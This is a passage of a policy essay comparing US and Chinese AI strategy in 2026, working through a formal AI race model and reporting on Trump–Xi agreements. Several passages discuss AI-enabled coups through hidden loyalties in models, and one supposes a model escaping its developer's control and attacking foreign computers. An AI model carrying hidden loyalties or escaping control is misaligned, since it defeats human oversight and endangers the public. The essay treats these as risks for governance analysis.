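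In the most recent initiative, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Trump has been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", so the name does not show that the government has decided to build a system far beyond human ability. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. The group also has to settle disputes inside the administration, where the Cabinet is fiercely divided, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

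At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force will commission the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, will build a system for laboratories to report hacks and other incidents. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

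| Initiative | Stated aim | Money | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | American dominance in AI | No budget of its own | Recommendations, which agencies carry out under existing law |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Faster scientific discovery | Energy Department funds, which Congress must approve; more than $320 million announced in December 2025 | Directs the department and its laboratories |
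| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead | None reported | No new powers reported; its members can use those of their own agencies |

The last entry is stronger than it looks. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, and Michael's department is a large customer. The task force has warned developers that it won't tolerate late incident reports, but so far it relies on a voluntary accord that Trump calls "morally binding".

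The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that the June memorandum on national security also puts faster adoption first. So judged by its own programmes, the American government resembles the Chinese government more than it resembles OpenAI. It has still made AGI more likely by approving data centres and leaving the laboratories largely free to choose their goals, so it doesn't need an AGI programme of its own.

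### How Chinese plans reach companies

China's central government promotes its preferences in AI by making them the cheapest option, writes Charles Sun of Yale in the DigiChina forum. It rarely tells a company which model to build. The finance ministry has proposed that agencies treat domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper than they are when comparing bids. A Chinese server priced at 1.2 million yuan would then count as 960,000 yuan and beat a foreign one at 1 million. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half, and provinces and cities add their own incentives.

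Chinese companies often act before the government requires them to. Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before officials had finished the Five-Year Plan, because public-sector customers in practice expected it. DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights also suits the government, but Sun interprets it as a commercial bet that a company short of compute can give its model away and compete on efficiency.

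Local officials are harder to steer. In recent years they rushed to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or anyone wanted the computing. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the new plan gives central planners more control over where data centres go and links existing ones into a national network, so that work can move to idle machines. Local robotaxi trials have gone better. By the spring of 2026, robotaxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six American cities with commercial services. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, attributes this partly to a hierarchical government that can coordinate laws, permits and local trials once it decides an industry is strategic.

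Chinese planners also think they depend too much on universities. Ben Murphy of CSET points out that state-run institutions produce a much larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that their researchers often have little contact with companies that could use the results. The new plan therefore gives leading firms more say over national projects and over how they spend public research money. If private developers gain influence, executives like Liang and Wu may be able to move some of that money towards AGI.

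### Spending and compute

Four American companies announced $650 billion in spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, roughly a ninth of that average per year. China's national AI fund, at just over $8 billion, would cover about five days of the four American companies' spending, and the Genesis Mission's first $320 million would cover about four hours.

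Public money makes up a larger share of AI investment in China than in the United States. In mid-2025 Bank of America forecast that Chinese investment in AI would reach $84–98 billion that year, and that more than half might come from government. Triolo reports that some large Chinese banks were also aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. Land, construction and electricity often cost less in China, so a comparison in dollars somewhat exaggerates the gap between Chinese and American investment. The exaggeration is smaller for chips, which are usually the largest expense in an AI data centre.

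Compute is harder to measure. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and many Chinese owners don't publish details, so the five-to-one ratio is rough. Chan expects Chinese developers to stay behind on compute unless American export controls or China's own chip industry change a great deal.

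Chinese models trail by much less than one might expect from this ratio, partly because of efficient engineering and partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their success, because the Chinese laboratories have also published innovations that leading American developers recognise. If a follower can get within months of the leader at a fraction of the cost, it is sensible under any political system to let American investors pay for the first attempt.

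### A choice or a shortage of chips?

China's emphasis on adoption could come from its political system. The Communist Party promises growth and stability, and has reason to distrust a technology it might not be able to control. The emphasis could also come from a lack of chips, since a country that can't match American training runs has to find other uses for AI. Chan cites both policy and necessity but doesn't try to separate them.

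The timing gives mixed evidence on whether the American chip controls led China to focus on deploying AI. In 2015, seven years before the controls, the State Council launched "Internet Plus", a programme to spread the internet through existing industries that closely resembles AI Plus, so Chinese leaders favoured this kind of policy before they had any chip shortage. But the five-year plan of 2021, also written before the controls, treated AI mainly as frontier research, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The shift to deployment came after the controls, but it also came after the release of ChatGPT, and there was much more AI to deploy in 2026 than in 2021.

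When the American government relaxed its controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have bought every chip on offer. China's shortage of advanced chips is therefore partly its own choice. This choice need not result from one-party rule. Any government that expected the United States to cut off supplies again might do the same, and France and India both responded to American refusals to supply computers by building their own.

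Other countries also make the political explanation look weaker. India has competitive elections and little compute, while the UAE is an autocracy with good access to American chips, yet both have concentrated on services they can use or sell. American officials want faster adoption as well. If governments this different all favour adoption, their preference probably reflects what most states can afford and what AI is already good for.

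The clearest sign of a political motive is concern about jobs. The *Qiushi* commentary recommends caution about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI, and the Five-Year Plan repeatedly discusses AI's effects on employment. A party that fears unrest would want slower adoption where AI threatens the most workers, even if that reduced productivity. Elected politicians worry about unemployment too, so the test would be whether Chinese officials hold back profitable uses of AI that democracies allow.

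Some Chinese scholars would probably advise against copying the Americans even if China had plenty of chips. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. The commentary published with Di's argument adds that China, whose economy is designed to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits, may have its own bubble. It is also easier for scholars to call the AI race foolish when their country lacks the chips to win it.

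A large increase in China's chip supply would be the best test of whether scarcity or political preference explains its present policy. If scarcity does, Chinese developers should use most of the new chips to train larger models, with government help. If political preference does, officials should keep directing compute to industry and limit AI that improves itself, even when those limits end China's chance of leading. A budget for "exploring pathways" to AGI would also be informative, because none has been published. On the evidence so far, scarce compute and the low cost of following the leading developers explain the companies' behaviour fairly well, while the political system is more useful for explaining why officials insist that AI remain controllable.

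### Is China ahead in adoption at all?

Chinese AI adoption looks impressive by number of users. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by mid-2026, according to an industry report cited in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*. Chan reports that Chinese models have also spread abroad, overtaking American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

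These numbers depend heavily on the method. For mid-2025, China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI, or about 36 per cent of the population. Microsoft, using data from its own products adjusted for gaps in coverage, put the Chinese figure for the second half of that year at about 16 per cent of working-age people and the American one at about 28 per cent. Microsoft's data covers China poorly because most people there use domestic apps, but the official count may include people who tried a chatbot only once. China was either well ahead of the United States or well behind it, depending on which Chinese figure one accepts. Download counts can also overstate use, because a developer can download a free model and never use it.

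Business use gives more reason for doubt. Companies usually access AI through cloud services, which Chinese organisations use much less than American ones. Schaefer cites figures from CAICT, a state-backed research institute, that put cloud adoption at about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. Chinese state-owned firms and government agencies have tended to keep their own servers, which leaves scarce AI chips scattered among small data centres that use them less efficiently.

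Even the *Qiushi* commentary warns that adoption may be widespread but superficial. A small manufacturer can pay very little to use a general model and still lack the data, staff and organisation to change how it makes things. Ding's theory predicts that the main gains come from those changes. China has cheap manufacturing and a large hardware industry, so its lead is more convincing in robotaxis and other physical products than in the offices and small factories that AI Plus also has to reach.

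## What different national aims do to a race

If Chinese officials mainly want useful AI while American laboratories want AGI, the two countries may not be racing for the same thing. This matters for safety because a developer that expects to lose the race by being cautious has a reason to be less careful. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the lead and how much its rivals mind losing, both of which political systems and alliances can change.

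### A simple model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Their model gives each team three numbers:

- Capability, *c*, is how good the team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, *s*, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Each team chooses its own.
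- Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team thinks it is for a rival to win safely than to win safely itself. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

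The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 10, rivals' capabilities typically differ by several points, and a team that skips every precaution gains only one point. If µ is 0.1, skipping precautions matters far more than skill.

### How a lead pays for safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would value that outcome at about *s* − *D*, the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if:

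*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*

If the leader's safety is above *D*/*e*, the runner-up cuts its precautions to get ahead, the leader cuts its own to stay in front, and this continues until the leader's safety falls to *D*/*e*. If *D*/*e* is more than 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so its safety is 1. Armstrong and colleagues get the same result but write the lead as Δ.

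With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. With enmity of 0.2, the leader can take complete precautions and the risk is zero. Nobody knows how to measure a lead of 0.2, so these percentages are not forecasts. The zero also depends on complete precautions always working, and no developer knows how to take such precautions for a superintelligent system.

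Reducing enmity does little to lower the risk when the leader is only very slightly ahead. With a lead of 0.02, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 98 to 96 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all possible capabilities. With µ at 1, they produce these results:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
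|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability.

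### When the two sides want different things

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. The variations that follow extend their model and are only illustrations.

If the two teams have different levels of enmity, only the runner-up's affects the result. The runner-up has to decide whether to overtake, while the leader prefers to win in any case. With a lead of 0.2, there is no risk of disaster if the leader's enmity is 1 and the runner-up's is 0.2. Swapping the two values raises the risk to 80 per cent.

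Chinese developers are behind, so what the Chinese government expects from an American victory matters more in this model than what Americans expect from a Chinese one. Political systems could affect that expectation, because a ruling party that thinks a stronger United States would try to overthrow it has more to fear than a government that expects only to lose some exports. American promises of "dominance" probably add to that fear.

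The next table starts with a lead of 0.2 and a runner-up with enmity of 0.5, then changes one or two things at a time.

| Change | Lead | Runner-up's enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| An ally adds 0.1 to the leader's capability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The same, but the runner-up feels more threatened | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
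| An ally adds 0.1 to the runner-up's capability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A new rival appears just behind the leader | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The runner-up doesn't want the prize | – | – | 1 | 0% |

An alliance therefore makes the race safer only if it adds more to the lead than to the runner-up's fear. In the third row, the two effects cancel exactly.

When the leader has several rivals, the one with the smallest ratio of lead to enmity (*D*/*e*) limits the leader's safety, and it may not be the closest rival. Suppose an American laboratory leads a domestic rival by 0.05 and a Chinese rival by 0.2. If the domestic rival's enmity is 0.1 and the Chinese rival's is 0.5, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.4, so the Chinese rival is the greater danger. If the domestic rival's enmity is 0.2 instead, its ratio falls to 0.25 and it becomes the greater danger.

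The result in the last row also depends on the leader knowing that its rival isn't racing. A leader that wrongly believes it has a competitor with enmity of 0.5 will still run a 60 per cent risk, even though no one is racing against it. American officials misjudged Japan's aims in the 1980s, and the evidence on China's aims is mixed.

### Later models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), where a lead only makes victory more likely. They call a race more "decisive" when a small lead makes a larger difference to the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team gains more by cutting a few precautions.

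They also found that teams can relax when they learn that the gap between them is wide, since the leader is safe and the others have little chance of catching up. Teams that learn the race is close take more risks. Whether governments should reveal their capabilities therefore depends on whether doing so would show a wide gap or a close race.

In both models, safety precautions only hold a developer back. In practice, a company that can't control its AI system will struggle to sell it to a hospital or an army, so some precautions help a developer compete. Both models also have each team choose its safety level only once, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from accidents if the accidents are small enough.

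The model also leaves out copying. A government that expects to copy the winner cheaply has less reason to race, which would mean lower enmity in the model. The models treat each side as one actor, but in the United States companies choose most of the precautions while the government decides which chips China can buy, so those who frighten the rival often don't set the safety level.

### The case for a democratic lead

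Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that democracies have to reach superintelligence first because a dictator who had it might never lose power. Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines in 1986 after much of the army changed sides. A ruler whose machines always obeyed would not face this danger, and could use software to find plotters before they acted. The ruler's winning coalition, which is selectorate theory's term for the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, would shrink to almost nobody.

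Aschenbrenner also thinks a large lead is good for safety, because a country two years ahead can pause for a few months when a model behaves dangerously. The race model supports this, since with enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a version with allies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Democracies would secure the chip supply, keep chips from adversaries and build a military advantage, then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. Sharing should make a rival less hostile. But the rival would face the chip restrictions and military build-up first, and would have to trust that the benefits would follow.

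Leads may also be too short to use for safety work. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. In December 2026 Chinese systems were still some months behind, so the American lead has lasted, but it is shorter than the years Aschenbrenner hoped for. Several competing American companies also share that lead. If China is three months behind but another American laboratory is only three weeks behind, the leading laboratory can't pause for three months without risking being overtaken.

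The argument is convincing about why a dictator's victory would be terrible, but less so about why going faster is the best way to prevent one. Speed may also cause a disaster that hurts everyone, or let the first dictator with superintelligence emerge in the country that wins the race.

### Could a democracy's own leaders seize power?

Someone who wants to overthrow a democracy from inside needs thousands of people to cooperate, including officers, police, officials and technicians. Any of them can refuse, resign or call a newspaper. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A company executive or an engineer could build a secret loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt.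 Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to hack, design weapons and plan a coup.

They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving any small group sole access to the best systems. They also recommend that governments buy from several suppliers and require military AI to follow the law.

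The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why this is difficult. A supplier that can restrict its model might stop an unlawful order, but it could also use that power for its own ends. If the government has full control, the model may obey whoever controls the government. A contract for "any lawful use" formally forbids using the model in a coup, but it gives little protection unless somebody can recognize an unlawful order and refuse it.

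Nobody has yet taken over a democracy this way, so the argument depends on how coups have worked and on what future systems will be able to do. A democracy is still better placed than China to prevent a takeover, because it has elections, and courts in which a company can challenge the government, as Anthropic did. But a race weakens these advantages if officials use it to justify secrecy, fewer suppliers and faster military adoption. People who want a democracy to lead therefore have good reason to care about how the leading country is organised as well as how fast it moves.

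### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American companies and commentators were warning of a Chinese race to superintelligence when there was little evidence of one. The warnings could be self-fulfilling. If American officials cut off China's chip supply because they think China is racing, Chinese officials will probably conclude that the United States wants to hold China back, and spend more on their own chips and models. Americans can then point to that spending as proof of a race. In the race model, such warnings raise the runner-up's enmity and persuade the leader that it has a competitor.

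People who warn about losing the race often have something to gain. As Abiri recounts, OpenAI told the American government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban, which did not become law, said that the United States might otherwise lose to China.

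Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether a country in an AI race should give up its safety rules, a policy Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The article leaves open whether the race is real. The policy would make sense only if the resulting lead lasted, the rules slowed developers down a lot, and moving faster made the country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, arguing that AI capabilities spread within months, clear rules can encourage investment, and weaker oversight makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely.

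The claim about investment is the least secure. Much of the research on how regulation affects innovation is about environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, and a rule on car exhausts may not have the same effects as a rule that delays a frontier model by six months. If rivals can catch up within months, a country gains little from dropping its rules, but slow rules can also put it behind within months. Short leads are therefore a better argument for limits on both countries than for limits on one alone.

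Rivalry over AI also has causes besides rhetoric. Some Chinese developers do want AGI, and either government could use better AI in a war. Changing how officials talk won't change either fact, but it could prevent some mistakes, particularly treating every Chinese AI programme as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Agreed limits, or the threat of sabotage

If nobody can control a superintelligent system, it matters little whose it is, and both sides have an interest in slowing down. In the race model, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, an unrestricted race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the runner-up. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up.

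The runner-up could do even better by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8 while the leader kept its promise. It would then win and get about 0.8. So an agreement needs inspections or some other way to catch cheating in time. It also needs to offer the runner-up something, because at an enmity of 1 the runner-up gets nothing from the leader's success, however safe it is, and has no reason to sign in good faith. A guaranteed share of the benefits would help, as would a believable promise from the leader not to use AI to overthrow the runner-up's government.

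Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect any state that tries to dominate the others with superintelligence to face sabotage, from cyberattacks on its training runs to missile strikes on its data centres. That threat should deter every state from trying. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because a huge secret programme would invite such sabotage.

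Deterrence has a large advantage over a treaty because neither side has to trust the other. But progress towards superintelligence is much less obvious than a missile launch, so a rival might attack a data centre that was training a medical model, or miss a breakthrough that needed few chips. The attacked government might also regard sabotage as the start of a war.

Sabotage could also make the race more dangerous, because an attack that only delays the leader narrows its lead. In the model, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 with enmity at 0.5 raises the risk of disaster from 60 to 90 per cent. The threat of sabotage helps only if it deters both sides from racing, so it works best alongside an agreement about what each side may build and how the other can check compliance.

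### An American-led project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a joint project, run by the United States, its allies and private companies, to train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. The proposal includes three other institutions. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would check their rules, and a chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules.

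Belfield expects the project to be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or by a single state. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and gradually absorb the other frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

In the race model, a merger of this kind helps by removing competitors who might be only weeks behind the leader and by pooling their capability, which increases the lead over China. Allies would also get a share of a frontier model that none of them could easily afford.

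The order of the steps is a weakness because China would watch its strongest rivals combine for years before anyone offered it an agreement. Its fear could cancel the safety gained from a larger lead, so talks with China would do more good before the merger than after it.

The economic case for a government project has also changed. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could provide. But the largest American technology companies together now spend that much on AI in a single year. Companies that can pay for their own data centres have little reason to hand their best work to a government project, so the American government might have to force them.

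Allies also have reason to hesitate before paying for a joint project. After the June order on Anthropic's models and the long wait for the AUKUS export exemption, an ally that did pay would want its own copy of the model, or at least a vote on who can use it.

Such rights would also make it harder for an American president, or the head of the project, to use the model to seize power. A single project without them would create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. A pilot project with shared control seems worth trying, perhaps for safety testing. Merging every other frontier developer into the project would be much harder to justify, at least until the allies had real control and China had a reason not to race against it.

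### What Trump and Xi agreed

In 2026 the United States and China tried to find common ground on AI despite having very different governments. At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The summit also created a trade board, but the board's focus on "non-sensitive goods" seems to exclude AI and advanced chips, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The two trade delegations discussed AI anyway in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

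Xi visited Washington later that month. According to the American record, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, but used "AI" throughout instead of "super intelligence". The White House had said both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term.

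Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the US and Chinese accounts differed on a more important point, military AI. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no military agreement. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control.

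| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again by November | The same, to meet again in November |
| September: incidents | A communication channel between the governments | The same |
| November: military AI | Both leaders agreed that people must be involved in major military actions | No agreement mentioned; Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

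The September agreement is therefore firmer, since both governments put it in writing. But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its models. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

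The channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, a quick message might stop Chinese officials from treating the incident as a deliberate attack. Such messages need not reveal which side is ahead, so they avoid most of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues associate with information about capabilities.

The November understanding would change little even if Bessent's account is complete, because a general who orders an attack by a thousand drones counts as human involvement even if the drones then choose their own targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is broader but much vaguer than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

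Neither agreement slowed the competition. The Commerce Department brought in its new chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that remained. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

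A democracy in decline and a one-party state can agree to talk and to warn each other about accidents, which requires little of either. Limits on training would be harder to agree on, because each government would have to let the other check its laboratories and might have to give up part of a lead. China's political system would make checking more difficult, since a Chinese laboratory that broke the rules would face no free press and few independent courts. American officials would also object to Chinese inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
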